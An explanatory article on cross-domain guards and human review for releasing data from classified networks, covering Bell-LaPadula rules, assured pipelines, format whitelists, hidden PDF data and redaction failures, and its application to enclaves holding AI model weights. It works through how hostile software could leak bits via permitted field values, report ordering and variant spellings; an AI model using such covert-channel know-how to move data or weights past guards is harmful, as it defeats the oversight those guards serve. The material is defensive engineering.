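# Release guards and human review for data leaving classified networks, and their use for enclaves that hold AI model weights

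## Classified networks and the problem of letting data out

Governments keep secret information on computer networks that have no ordinary connection to the internet or to the less secret networks they use for routine work. Some of what people write on the secret networks still has to reach readers outside them. Moving it out is called a high-to-low transfer, and agencies usually control these transfers with guards and human review. A guard is a device that examines each item and passes it only if it meets a release policy. In human review, a person with a security clearance reads the item and takes responsibility for releasing it. Engineers built the first guards in the late 1970s, and one of the earliest combined the two methods by sending email out of a classified system through a human reviewer.

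### Levels and domains

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the levels of secrecy. Information is Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe the damage, and if there is significant doubt between two levels, the lower one applies. Everything else is unclassified but not necessarily public, and an unclassified government network may hold many personnel files.

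Those levels apply to information, and they extend to computers through security domains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) defines a security domain as a system or group of systems under one consistent security policy and one organization's control. An organization usually has one domain for each level, so a ministry might have an internet-connected network for daily business and a separate Secret one. A domain can also sit inside another, as when a Secret network contains an enclave open only to Australian citizens. When two domains connect, engineers call the more trusted one the high side and the other the low side. The terms are relative, so a Secret network is the high side when connected to an unclassified network and the low side when connected to a Top Secret one.

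The domains stay apart because low-side users lack the clearance for high-side material, and because the low side usually connects to other networks. A secret that spills onto an office network with an internet connection may spread beyond the office. The strictest separation is an air gap, where there is no permanent link and data crosses only on removable media or through a purpose-built interface. People still bridge air gaps temporarily by carrying discs from one machine to the other. When the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) won approval for an automated link between its unclassified and classified software-development systems, it described the process that such links replace as "sneaker-net", which often meant burning CDs by hand (DISA, 2025).

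### Why a lunch menu needs a release decision

A typical secret network does not sort its own contents. It runs at "system high", which NIST's *system high mode*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines by its users: each of them has clearance and formal approval for everything on the system, and a need to know at least some of it. Some files may still be off limits to a user who has no need to know what is in them, but since everyone on the system is cleared for everything, the machines never have to keep a Secret file away from someone with a lower clearance. That makes them much easier to build. (The entry carries a note that the term was due for deletion from the official vocabulary. The practice has outlived the note.)

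Releasing data from the Secret system is difficult because the system was not designed to keep classification levels apart, so its labels are unreliable. Software on the system writes the word "unclassified" at the top of a document, and faulty or malicious software could write the same word at the top of a war plan. Staff therefore treat everything on the system as Secret until an authorized person determines otherwise. For example, a canteen lunch menu could not damage national security, so it would not qualify for classification under the executive order. If a clerk types it on the Secret network, however, it still needs a release decision before it can go to the caterer.

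The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees American contractors that hold classified material, includes this rule in its *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020). Employees who move data off those contractors' classified systems sign the form to accept that all media from a system must be labeled and handled at the highest level of data on that system, unless they carry out a set high-to-low procedure. The same rule applies to paper. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines a "safeguarding statement" as a line on a printout that gives the highest classification the system was processing at the time and requires staff to protect the page at that level until an authorized person determines its true classification.

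System high errs on the side of protecting too much, so harmless items join the same review queue as dangerous ones. A reviewer at the exit of such a network can expect to read many harmless items and has to stay alert for the rare dangerous one.

### Data going in, data going out

A file moving up from the low side may carry malicious code that could corrupt the high side's data or stop its systems working, while a file moving down may disclose a secret. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes an attack that combines these risks, in which an attacker on the low side sends up malicious software that then leaks data back down the return path. Anyone designing an exit therefore has to allow for release requests from honest users whose infected machines have altered the file, as well as from spies.

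Imports and exports also need different remedies. A gateway can convert an imported file into another format, which tends to break any hidden code while preserving the text and pictures, and nobody has to understand the content. Conversion does much less for exports. It may strip out hidden material, but a secret written in plain sight survives the change from a word-processor file to a text file. Whether an item may leave depends on what it means to someone who knows the subject, which is the main reason people still review exports. Mistakes with exports are also harder to undo, because nobody can recall a secret once readers have copied it, while a technician can wipe a computer infected by an import.

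Data moving up to a more classified network and data moving down from it involve different threats, so they take different routes. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), sets the rules for that country's government systems. Its *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025) requires any two-way gateway between a Secret network and a less classified one to have separate upward and downward paths on physically separate equipment.

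### Guards and the things they resemble

A cross-domain solution is any controlled interface through which people reach different security domains or data moves between them. There are three types. A transfer solution moves files or messages from one domain to another. An access solution lets one person work in several domains from the same desk by sending keystrokes in and a picture of the screen out, without moving any files. The user needs clearance for the highest domain they can reach, and the typical accident is typing a secret into the wrong window. A multilevel system stores items of every level together, tags each one, and shows users only what their clearance allows. This would remove much of the need for transfers, but it depends on trusting one machine to keep all the levels apart. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considered that so hard to assure that Australia had authorized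 no such system when the agency last updated its guidance, in 2021.

A guard belongs with the transfer solutions. Readers who know commercial security products may take it for one of several more familiar things.

Guards are most similar to firewalls. A firewall mainly controls which machines may connect to which others, and through what services. Once its rules permit a connection, it lets most of the traffic through. A guard ends the connection on its own high side, takes out the item, and checks it against the policy. If the item passes, the guard sends it over a new connection on the low side. A guard blocks by default. Its builders also have to show that the checks keep working while someone attacks the device, which few buyers ask of an office firewall.

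A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A diode pointing into a secret network protects very strongly against leaks, because nothing can come back through it. One pointing outward stops attackers from entering through the exit but doesn't restrict what leaves, so designers often put diodes on either side of a guard.

Companies buy data-loss prevention software to catch leaks such as customer records leaving by email. These products typically look for material they can recognize as sensitive and let the rest through. A guard should instead stop anything it cannot recognize as permitted. The Australian guidance lists data-loss prevention as one of many possible components of a cross-domain solution, and warns that searching for forbidden words will not by itself stop someone who is deliberately trying to get data out.

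Some manufacturers and officials use "guard" to mean the whole installation, while others mean a single filtering appliance within it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has recently moved away from describing a box between two networks. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) presents cross-domain work as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organization's data flows. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency replaces the box with a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds up confidence in data as it moves. The United States still certifies products under the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a June memorandum that replaced a 1990 directive. Under this policy, the director of the National Security Agency tests cross-domain products for approval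 and, through an interagency committee, sets the requirements for national security systems.

### Downgrading, declassification and redaction

All of these devices enforce a decision about what may leave, and that decision can take several legally distinct forms. The 2009 executive order defines declassification as the authorized change of information from classified to unclassified. It uses downgrading in a narrow sense, to mean a ruling that information classified at one level will now be classified at a lower one, such as Secret instead of Top Secret. Both change the information's status without changing its content. Only certain people may do either: the official who first classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, if they hold classification authority, and officials with written delegation. Leaked information stays classified, even after a newspaper publishes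 it, until one of these people declassifies it.

Redaction removes the sensitive passages from a document so that the rest can go to readers with a lower clearance or none. The removed passages keep their classification. American rules make this easier by requiring the originating agency to mark which portions of a classified document are classified, and at what level, so in principle an editor can extract the unclassified paragraphs.

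Someone only has to confirm that the lunch menu was always harmless. It fits neither description, because it was never classified and contains nothing to remove. People who work with guards tend to use "downgrading" for all of these ways of moving data to a lower level, whether someone cuts the sensitive content or decides that it was never that sensitive. This broad sense is more useful for describing transfers, but the legal distinction still limits what an employee at the exit may do. A transfer agent without declassification authority can recognize unclassified material and cut classified material out, but cannot decide that a Secret sentence is no longer Secret.

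### A weather report leaves the network

Suppose a forecaster at an air base writes a two-page weather report on a Secret network. The first page is prose about wind, cloud and visibility over the coming week, and the second has a table of readings and a chart. A relief organization flying into the same region has asked for the report, but can receive it only on an unclassified network. Nearly all of the report is information any weather service would publish, but on the first page the forecaster mentions that the cloud over the northern airstrip should clear in time for Thursday's departures, which are secret.

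It would have been easiest to write the report on the unclassified network, and security agencies recommend looking for ways to avoid a transfer, but this report is already on the classified network. The forecaster marks the sentence about Thursday as Secret and the other portions as unclassified, then requests a release. On DCSA's form, the manager who nominates a transfer agent agrees to have such transfers done "only when absolutely necessary", so someone should now ask whether the relief organization needs the report.

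Next the forecaster prepares a version for release, redacting the sentence about Thursday, which remains Secret on the network where it was written. If the relief organization had needed that sentence, the request would have had to go to an official with the power to declassify it. The forecaster then saves the text and the table as plain text and the chart as a simple image. The DCSA template lists only five file types for such transfers: plain text, web pages and three image formats. It does not list word-processor files, and one might well have kept the deleted sentence in its editing history.

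A reviewer now reads the new version against the classification guide, which lists the facts that are secret and their classification levels. The reviewer has to know enough about the base to notice, for example, that the table gives hourly readings for an airstrip that is officially unused. An older American procedure, *trusted download*, gave this job to a "knowledgeable user" with extensive knowledge of the relevant guides, and allowed that person to examine as little as 20 percent of a large printed product. A two-page document is short enough to get a full reading, but under the older procedure a 20,000-page one might not have. Allowing reviewers to check only a sample was an early sign of how badly human review copes with volume.

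If the reviewer approves, the report goes to the guard, which checks that the files are of a permitted type, that their labels allow release and that they contain no listed words. If any check fails, the guard sends the report back. If the report passes, it crosses to the low side over a one-way link, or on a disc where no such link exists. In New Zealand, it would have to go through a network at an intermediate level, because GCSB forbids any gateway that lets data flow directly from a Secret network to an unclassified one. The same rules require a designated person to authorize every export and the agency to log it. If information from the report later turns up in the press, investigators can use the log to find out what left the network and who approved it.

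Developers of advanced AI face a similar problem with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential directive now requires US agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. The weights have to stay in, but a model is of little use unless its outputs and the results of tests run on it can come out.

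## How a guard works and why it must be trusted

A reviewer had approved the forecaster's weather report before it reached the guard, but the report still had to move from a Secret network to an unclassified one. On a computer that strictly enforces secrecy levels, ordinary programs cannot move it there. A guard can, because its owners have exempted it from one of the computer's basic rules, so they have to trust it not to release the wrong data.

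*vCDS*, a 2021 design from US Air Force and university researchers (Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues), describes a guard as a trusted application. The guard sits on the only route from the high side to the low side. It can read from the high side and write to the low side, but it writes an item only after the item has passed every check in the release policy.

A trusted program is one whose failure could break the system's security, so its owners depend on it whether or not they have good reason to. Daughety and colleagues call a system "trustworthy" only if its builders have proved that it behaves correctly.

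### No reading up, no writing down

A guard breaks a rule from a mathematical model of computer security. Bell and LaPadula (1973) began to set out the model in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for MITRE, an American research organization. In the model, every running program and every file has a level of secrecy. A program may read only files at or below its own level ("no reading up") and may write only to files at or above its own level ("no writing down").

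The ban on writing down stops a program running at Secret from saving anything, even harmless text, to an unclassified file. It is needed because an honest, cleared user may unknowingly run software that contains malicious code. A word processor with such code in it has the user's full access to Secret files, and without the ban it could quietly copy them to a place where anyone can read them.

Together the two rules block every release. Suppose a program at level P copies information from file A to file B. It needs A ≤ P to read A and P ≤ B to write to B, so A ≤ B, and information can stay at its level or rise but cannot fall. A chain of programs cannot lower the level either, because each copy obeys the same inequality. A release from Secret to unclassified needs B < A, so any program allowed to read the Secret file has to write down to release it.

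Strict systems also prevent programs from releasing a file by relabeling it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for government systems, describes mandatory access control, a type of policy under which programs can neither change the labels on files nor choose the labels of new ones. Under the catalogue, an organization may exempt certain "trusted subjects" from some or all of these limits, but should give each only the minimum privileges its job requires. The part of a guard that downgrades data is a trusted subject.

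The operating system determines how narrow that exception can be. *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* (Heckman, Schell and Reed, 2012) describes a guard that runs on GEMSOS, an operating system that gives each program two labels. The read label is the highest level the program may read, and the write label is the lowest level to which it may write. An ordinary program has the same level for both, so the Bell-LaPadula rules apply to it in full. A trusted subject has a read label above its write label. With a read label of Secret and a write label of unclassified, it can release Secret material but can't read anything Top Secret, and GEMSOS enforces that range even if the program's own code is faulty or hostile. But the range doesn't restrict content, so a hostile program could still release any Secret file it can reach.

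### One message through the pipeline

Heckman and colleagues therefore restrict what the downgrading program can reach. They use an assured pipeline, a sequence of programs in which each can receive data only from the one before it and send it only to the one after it. Nothing outside the sequence can interfere with the data, and no item can skip a stage.

The pipeline needs integrity labels as well as secrecy labels. Secrecy labels stop secrets from flowing down to lower levels, while integrity labels stop unreliable data from flowing into places that have to stay reliable. This guard's integrity labels contain categories called ic1, ic2 and ic3. A program can modify a message store only if the program's write label includes every category on the store. All the programs and stores in the guard have ic1, and nothing outside the guard does.

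If the forecaster sent the weather report through this guard, with High standing for Secret and Low for unclassified, it would travel as follows:

1. The forecaster's computer copies the file to the high queue, a directory on the guard. An input handler manages the network traffic and advances a counter to signal that a message is waiting.
2. The change in the counter wakes the input queue manager, which moves the report to the high buffer.
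3. The downgrader reads the report from the high buffer, applies the release policy and writes the releasable version to the low buffer.
4. The output queue manager copies that version to the low queue.
5. A computer on the unclassified network asks for the file, and an output handler delivers it.

| Message store | Secrecy | Integrity categories | Program that fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High queue | High | ic1 | Input handler |
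| High buffer | High | ic1, ic2 | Input queue manager |
| Low buffer | Low | ic1, ic2 | Downgrader |
| Low queue | Low | ic1, ic2, ic3 | Output queue manager |

Of the five programs, only the downgrader can move information from High to Low. The queue managers have a smaller exemption, which lets them move data into a store with one more integrity category. The two network handlers have no exemption. This is the best feature of the design, because network software is complicated and exposed to attackers, and an attacker who takes over the input handler still cannot write to Low.

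In a subtler attack, the attacker could swap the approved weather report for another Secret document while the report waits in the high queue. The downgrader would then have to catch the substitute from its content alone, unless it could check that this was the exact file the reviewer had approved. Heckman and colleagues mention verifying a digital signature as an example of a step that designers could add before the downgrader, but this step looks necessary when a human reviews files upstream.

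### Filters, quarantine and the audit record

Heckman and colleagues say little about what happens inside the downgrader. In working guards, the release decision usually comes from a series of filters, such as the format, label and word checks on the weather report. The order matters because a word search can miss text in a file that the software has misread. NIST recommends a single line of filters for each type of data, because an item could miss a filter if the line split into parallel branches. It also requires a separate program, the orchestration engine, to confirm that the filters ran in the right order and finished without errors, so a file is not approved if a filter crashes partway through it.

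Filters can also share a flaw, so NIST asks for redundant filters with different code, such as two JPEG checkers that use image libraries from different vendors. An attacker would then need a picture that defeats both. Cloudaware's *AC-4(32) Information Flow Enforcement* reproduces another rule from the NIST catalogue, on the process that carries content from one filter pipeline to another. This process must not filter anything itself. It checks the record showing that filtering succeeded, then passes the content on. It is easier to inspect because it does so little.

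When an item fails a check, the guard can block it, remove the offending part, modify it or quarantine it. The US Air Force's ISSE guard uses quarantine. According to CSIAC, a US Defense Department information center, ISSE immediately moves a file that fails a filter from the transfer queue to a reviewer's inbox. An optional tool lets people on the high side run the filters on their own work and correct it before submitting it. This saves honest users a lot of waiting, but it would presumably also let a dishonest user reword a secret until it passed the filters.

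The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that unsuccessful transfers give people on the low side no security-related feedback. If part of the guard breaks, the usual response is to block all transfers until it is working securely again. The agency also advises against running a guard while its audit functions are in doubt.

The audit record should include the files that left, each enforcement decision, and every change to the guard's configuration, because an administrator could switch off a filter for five minutes and then restore it. The Australian guidance also assigns the guard and the audit system to different administrators, so that no single person can alter the whole path.

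### The operating system underneath

All of this depends on the operating system enforcing the labels. An attacker who controls the operating system can change a label, skip a filter or write straight to the low side. Heckman and colleagues argued that most guards on the market were open to exactly this. In January 2012 the US government's list of approved cross-domain products had 28 entries, 19 of them transfer products, and most of the transfer guards appeared to run on ordinary commercial technology. (The authors describe their examination of the list as cursory.)

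Their first example was a commercial version of ISSE, which its manufacturer said would run on Trusted Solaris. Bell, the co-author of the 1973 model, had called Trusted Solaris "inadequate to counter any focused attack". Their second example was a guard that ran on Red Hat Linux with SELinux, a set of mandatory access controls from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA itself described SELinux as "very unlikely by itself to meet any interesting definition of secure system".

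They worried most about subversion, where someone plants hidden code in the software before the customer receives it. Such code can pass every test and act only when it meets a trigger, so testing alone offers little protection. The guards they criticized typically also lacked a strong way to confirm that the software at each site was the approved version.

The proposed solution was GEMSOS, which the NSA had evaluated at Class A1, the highest grade in its criteria for trusted computers. That grade requires a formal specification of the system, a mapping from the specification to the source code, and an analysis of covert channels, which are paths that can carry data but weren't designed to. GEMSOS also checks cryptographic seals on its own software when it starts, and shuts down if it finds a problem.

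The paper's claims call for some caution because all three authors worked for Aesec, the company the guard is named after. The NSA evaluated GEMSOS with ordinary, single-level application programs, so the top grade applies to the platform and not to the guard on top of it, though the evaluators did note that GEMSOS correctly confines trusted subjects to their range. The paper mentions an initial prototype but reports no attempt to break it. The complaint about other guards is better supported than the proposed replacement, because the sharpest criticisms came from Bell and from the NSA, which had itself published SELinux.

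Nine years later Daughety and colleagues made much the same complaint. They added that outsiders could not check existing guards without access to the specifications and test results, which were not available. Their own design runs on seL4, a very small operating-system kernel with formal proofs of its security properties.

### Small filters and one-way hardware

Another reply to Heckman and colleagues is to arrange the guard so that an attacker gains little by taking over an operating system. Software on one machine converts each file to a simple format. A field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task, then checks that the result is in that format, and a one-way link carries it across. The chip can do this check without an operating system. Tutin, writing for the security company Glasswall, describes converting in software and verifying in hardware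 as a method for imports, and it can also work for exports. Hardware alone handles complicated files badly, so the software does the conversion and the chip only checks the result. An attacker who controls the software can still choose what it produces, but can only get files in the simple format past the chip.

The NSA has moved in this direction. BAE Systems' *Cloud burst securing data cross domains* reports that the agency's "Raise the Bar" requirements shifted from software on commercial servers toward hardware because commercial operating systems and machines are too complex to trust fully. BAE sells such products, but if its account is right, the NSA concedes much of the 2012 complaint. The requirements also come with acceptable design patterns, one of which follows the architecture of X-ARBITOR, a modular guard that the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) describes as adaptable to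 new missions without giving up the required security.

Separation also helps inside the guard. The Australian guidance recommends different operating systems and software along the path, so that one flaw doesn't compromise every stage. Filters that handle complex files should reset between sessions, which removes an attacker who got in through an earlier file.

Recent British guidance assumes that capable attackers will find a way into individual parts of a system. The NCSC wrote its 2026 guidance for organizations whose attackers can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and chain several together. Digital Watch lists AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses among the agency's reasons for revising the guidance. Six design principles replace the older set for new systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*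 lists 13 principles in the older set, including isolating sessions and preventing unauthorized export.

These measures reduce reliance on the operating system, but they work best on simple data, and the data that guards carry has grown steadily more complicated. ISSE began in 1988 as the USAFE Guard, named after the US Air Forces in Europe, solely to distribute threat updates. By the time CSIAC described it, the system could transfer more than 140 file types, including Office documents, databases, chat and video. A chip can completely check a fixed-format threat message, but it would be much harder to build one that could completely check a slide presentation with a spreadsheet inside it.

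### Correct enforcement and correct policy

Even a guard that nobody can subvert may release secrets, because its policy may permit them. The owner needs the guard to release only what its policy permits, and the policy to permit only what is safe to release. Arguments about operating systems, pipelines and diodes concern only the first requirement. People who call a guard "high assurance" often leave it unclear which of the two they mean.

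Proof can help keep R inside P, since engineers can define both in terms a machine can check. But the evidence for GEMSOS supports only the claim that the downgrader stays within its range. Someone still has to examine whether the downgrader's filters carry out the policy. Heckman and colleagues acknowledge that the operating system alone can never assure a high-to-low transfer.

No proof about the software can show that P lies inside S, because S depends on what the information would mean to an adversary. A flawless guard would have passed a table of weather readings for the officially unused airstrip if every number was in the right format and no listed word appeared. Heckman and colleagues give the example of the US census, which publishes summaries soon after the count but must keep the raw returns closed for 72 years. A guard can enforce "summaries only" perfectly and still release the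 summary for a village with one household, which would reveal that household's data.

ISSE's size limit is another case. The guard accepts only files under 2 gigabytes, but a companion tool cuts larger files into pieces that fit, sends them through in parallel and reassembles them on the other side, so there is almost no limit on the total. That is fine for the high-resolution photographs the tool was built to carry, but an organization guarding model weights, which can fill very large files, would need to limit the total volume leaving over time. The Australian guidance recommends monitoring volume and acting when it passes a threshold.

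The NIST catalogue allows human review where a fully automated decision is not possible, and Heckman and colleagues expect that word searches and sanitizing programs will often need it. Owners can also make P smaller. A policy that releases only a temperature between –50 and 50 degrees, once an hour, gives an adversary very little opportunity to leak data, and a reviewer can understand the whole policy.

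## Format whitelists and hidden data

A format whitelist lists the only file types, fields and values that a guard will pass. In the temperature example, a guard that accepts only whole degrees allows just 101 messages and blocks everything else, including kinds of leak that nobody has thought of.

The alternative is a blacklist, which names what to stop. An omission from a blacklist lets a secret out, quite possibly without anyone noticing. With a whitelist, owners learn of omissions because people complain when their harmless files are blocked, and the only loss is time. But the easiest way to stop the complaints is to add another file type, so whitelists tend to grow, as the one on the Air Force's ISSE guard did.

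GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) requires agencies to enforce a list of permitted content types on classified systems and to base the list on what their work needs. Its example is an email filter that allows only Microsoft Office documents and PDF files. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) gives the same example. Such a filter still lets a lot through, because an Office document can contain text, pictures, tables and other whole files. A strong whitelist also restricts the fields inside the file and the values inside those fields. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, whose catalogue of controls closely follows NIST's, calls for "fully enumerated formats" when data moves between security domains.

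### A position report with six fields

Suppose the air base lends trucks to the relief organization, and the organization wants to track them from its unclassified network. The trucks' positions arrive on the Secret network, where a program writes a short report for each truck every ten minutes.

The guard first checks that the message is no longer than the longest valid report and has exactly six fields, with the right names in the right order. It rejects the message if anything follows the last field, even a single character. It then checks that each field has the right type and length, such as four digits for the time, and finally that each value is possible. A time of 2575 has four digits but fails this last check, as does a latitude of 95.00. If everything passes, the guard writes a new message from the accepted values and discards the original.

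| Field | Rule | Permitted values | Most bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | One of 64 listed call signs | 64 | 6.0 |
| Time | Four digits, 0000 to 2359, a real time of day | 1,440 | 10.5 |
| Latitude | –90.00 to 90.00, always two decimals | 18,001 | 14.1 |
| Longitude | –180.00 to 179.99, always two decimals | 36,000 | 15.1 |
| Heading | Three digits, 000 to 359 | 360 | 8.5 |
| Status | MOVING, STOPPED, LOADING or BROKEN | 4 | 2.0 |

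The last column comes from a simple rule. One bit is enough to choose between two options, so a field with N permitted values can carry at most log₂ N bits. The number of different reports is the product of the six counts, and the logarithm of that product is the most information one report can carry:

log₂(64 × 1,440 × 18,001 × 36,000 × 360 × 4) ≈ 56.3 bits

Malicious software that controls every field of a truck's report could hide about 56 bits in it, or about seven characters of ordinary computer text. A truck that reports every ten minutes sends 144 reports a day, so the software could get out about 8,100 bits per truck per day, or roughly one kilobyte. This limit holds however clever the attacker is, which is unusual in computer security. It doesn't cover timing, though. A report that comes early, late or not at all can also be a signal, but a guard can remove most of that signal by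 sending reports on a fixed schedule.

Now someone asks for a seventh field, "remarks", so that drivers can mention a blocked road. It allows up to 200 characters from a set of 40 (the letters, the digits, a space and three punctuation marks). The field can carry 200 × log₂ 40, or about 1,064 bits, which is 19 times as much as the other six fields together. If the designer forgets to cap its length, only the guard's file-size limit restricts how much it can carry.

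The remarks field also allows honest mistakes. Someone could accidentally type the forecaster's secret about Thursday's departures into a 200-character remark, but not into a compass heading.

GCSB's *Data Transfers* (2025) makes the same distinction. Its checking requirements are slightly lighter for exports that have no free-text fields and a predefined set of permitted values for every field. These and all other exports need marking checks, format checks, size limits, keyword searches, a search for unexpected attachments, logging, and monitoring for unusual use. The only extra control for other exports is a limit on data types. Even a numeric report goes through the keyword search, presumably in case the format check has failed.

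### Taking a document apart

A position report has six parts, while a document may have thousands, some of them inside others. A careful guard deals with it in five steps:

1. **Identify the true type.** Anyone can rename a file, so the guard looks at the contents, starting with the signature that most formats have at the beginning of the file. It then checks the rest against the specification for that format.
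2. **Take the file apart.** The guard separates the text, pictures, attachments and metadata (data about the file, such as its author's name). It unpacks archives and decrypts anything encrypted. The Canadian catalogue prohibits nesting files inside files more deeply than the inspection tools can follow.
3. **Check each part by the rules for its own type.** A picture inside a report goes through the same checks as a picture sent alone.
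4. **Discard whatever the guard does not understand, or block the whole file.** Australian rules block any file that the filters cannot inspect. The older American procedure, *trusted download*, told human reviewers something similar: if they found unintelligible data in a text file, they had to assume that it was classified at the level of the whole system.
5. **Rebuild.** The guard writes a new file from the parts that passed, following the specification exactly.

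Most of the protection comes from the last step, because a rebuilding program copies only what its programmers decided to keep. The alternative, which security agencies call sanitization, is to keep the original file and remove the dangerous parts. GCSB rates this as less secure than converting the file to another format. Sanitization works like a blacklist, since the cleaning program removes only the kinds of hidden data that its programmers knew about. The Canadian catalogue describes conversion to a normalized form as among the most effective defenses against "large classes of data exfiltration".

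This takes a lot of work because somebody has to write rules for each format. Between 2012 and 2018, the NSA published at least a dozen guides to inspecting and sanitizing particular formats and protocols. The first covered web traffic and JPEG, and later ones covered email, GIF, TIFF, PNG and MPEG-2 video.

Rebuilding also complicates human review, because the rebuilt file is not the one the reviewer approved and won't match a digital signature on the original. *Trusted download* generally avoided this problem by having staff convert the file first and then review the result. With that order, the guard only has to verify that the approved file is in the clean format and that nobody has changed it since. Slide presentations were an exception. Exporting a slide as a picture merges its layers, so staff first had to pull objects apart in the original program to see what lay underneath.

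### What a document holds that its reader does not see

A guard has to go to this trouble because files such as PDFs can contain data that doesn't appear on the page. The NSA's *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008) lists eleven kinds of content that a PDF may contain without the publisher's knowledge.

The simplest kind of hidden data is metadata. Earlier edits can also survive, because some programs save a change by adding it to the file and leaving the old version in place. A search index inside the file may retain words the author has deleted from the text. Text covered by a black rectangle usually remains in the file, because the rectangle is a separate object on top of it. A file can also have other files attached to it, or contain a large, detailed photograph that the page displays at the size of a stamp. It may also contain data that viewing programs never display because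 nothing else in the file refers to it.

The format allows so much that all of this is harder to police. Its specification ran to 1,310 pages at the time. Adobe's viewer also repaired damaged files so that people could open them, so a file could break the specification and still look normal on the screen.

Simpler formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. GIF was one of the few image formats that *trusted download* permitted, but a GIF can contain several pictures in sequence. One common viewing program did not show all of them, so the procedure barred that program from reviews. A reviewer who sees only what a program displays cannot vouch for the rest of the file.

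A US government training document from 2006, *Sample Document to Illustrate Hidden Data*, looks like a clean office memo but contains hidden information. The memo directs all employees to remove such information before they release anything.

### Black boxes and a hidden tab

In May 2005 the Pentagon posted a report on its website about American soldiers in Iraq accidentally killing an Italian secret service agent. Someone had blacked out the sensitive passages in the PDF, but according to Route Fifty's *NSA urges use of better redaction methods* (2006), readers could recover them by copying and pasting. After this and several similar leaks, the NSA issued step-by-step guidance on redaction.

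That guidance, quoted in FAS's *NSA Redacting with Confidence*, warned that "merely converting" a Word document to PDF does not remove all the sensitive metadata. Both the New Zealand and the Australian rules nevertheless give Word to PDF as their first example of a safe conversion. Those rules cover imports as well as exports, and for an export, conversion helps only if the new format cannot store the hidden material. Both sets of rules also list PDF to plain text, which is much more effective at removing hidden material.

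The NSA's 2008 procedure for PDFs required more than conversion. The user first cleaned the source document and turned off scripts, then had Adobe's software regenerate the whole file, and finally ran a separate search for hidden text. The agency acknowledged that this would miss some hidden data, including pictures behind other pictures and text that an object only partly covered, and it recommended a careful manual check before conversion. Later guidance, *Redaction of PDF Files Using Adobe Acrobat Professional X*, described a new one-button cleaning function. It noted that, with earlier versions, complex structures such as layered diagrams might have kept hidden data even after the user had completed every step.

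Despite good instructions, agencies still publish PDFs that contain hidden data. SoS-VO's *Not Just Hands, Your PDFs Also Need to be Sanitized* describes a study of more than 39,000 PDFs published by 75 security agencies in 47 countries. Only seven of the agencies sanitized their files, and 65 percent of the sanitized files still contained sensitive information. The PDF Association, the format's industry body, examined PDFs that the US Justice Department had released before its large document release of December 2025. Two decades after the Pentagon's mistake, some of these files still had black boxes over text that readers could recover by copying and pasting.

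The Police Service of Northern Ireland made a more dangerous mistake in August 2023, when it answered a freedom of information request by publishing a spreadsheet with a hidden tab. *PSNI facing a £750k fine following spreadsheet error* (2024), a statement from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, reports that the tab contained the surname, initials, rank and role of all 9,483 serving officers and staff. The people who handled the file had the same job as a release reviewer, although the file did not come from a classified network. Six of them missed the tab, according to Lewis Silkin's *PSNI faces £750,000 fine from ICO over major data breach* (2024). The National Law Review explains that the planning team, its head and the official who decided on the release had inspected only the visible tab.

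Officers noticed the breach the same day, and the website soon deleted the file. Six days later the police said they were assuming dissident republicans had it. Local Government Lawyer's *Police force issued with £750k fine for "serious" data breach* reports that the regulator fined the force £750,000 and found that "simple-to-implement procedures" could have prevented the breach.

One such procedure is to convert the spreadsheet to comma-separated values, a plain-text format that holds a single table. The New Zealand and Australian rules both list this conversion. The hidden tab would either have been left out or been exported as a second file that anyone could open. Six people had already missed the tab, so the conversion would probably have helped more than a seventh reviewer.

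### Secrets in permitted values

Even if the format check works perfectly and every truck report contains only six permitted values, a sender who controls those values can use them as a code. An accomplice on the low side who knows the code could read a heading of 214 degrees as a message that has nothing to do with the truck. This is steganography, the hiding of information inside data that looks ordinary. A format check can't detect it, because the policy permits all the values. The whitelist guarantees only that each truck report carries no more than 56.3 bits.

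The owner can lower that number, most effectively by rounding. If the guard rounds the coordinates to a tenth of a degree (about 11 kilometers north to south), reduces the heading to eight compass points and fills in the time from its own clock, the ceiling falls to 33.6 bits. The guard could also compare each position with the last one. On this coarser grid, a truck that can move at most two squares in any direction between messages has only 25 possible positions, which take 4.6 bits instead of 22.6. However, the guard then needs memory and more code, and the owner has to trust both.

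The order of reports can also hide data. If the guard sends reports from 20 trucks in one batch, the sender can arrange them in 20! ways, so their order can carry 61 bits. That is more than a whole report could carry before the rounding. Sorting the batch by call sign reduces the capacity of the ordering to zero.

The guard should also use canonical rebuilding, writing its own version of every value in a single fixed form. Otherwise, a sender could write a position on the equator as 0.00, –0.00 or 0.0 and hide a small amount of data in the choice without changing the position. The figure of 56.3 bits assumes canonical rebuilding. If the guard passed on the original text with its variant spellings and spaces, the true ceiling would be higher.

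These measures can't bring the ceiling on hidden data below what the recipient needs to learn. If the relief organization has to know which of 25 squares a truck is in, and the guard can't check this independently, hostile software can leak 4.6 bits by lying about the square. It risks detection, since someone may notice that the truck is somewhere else. Changing the last decimal of an exact position would be much safer, because the report would stay close enough to the truth that nobody would question it, but rounding removes those digits.

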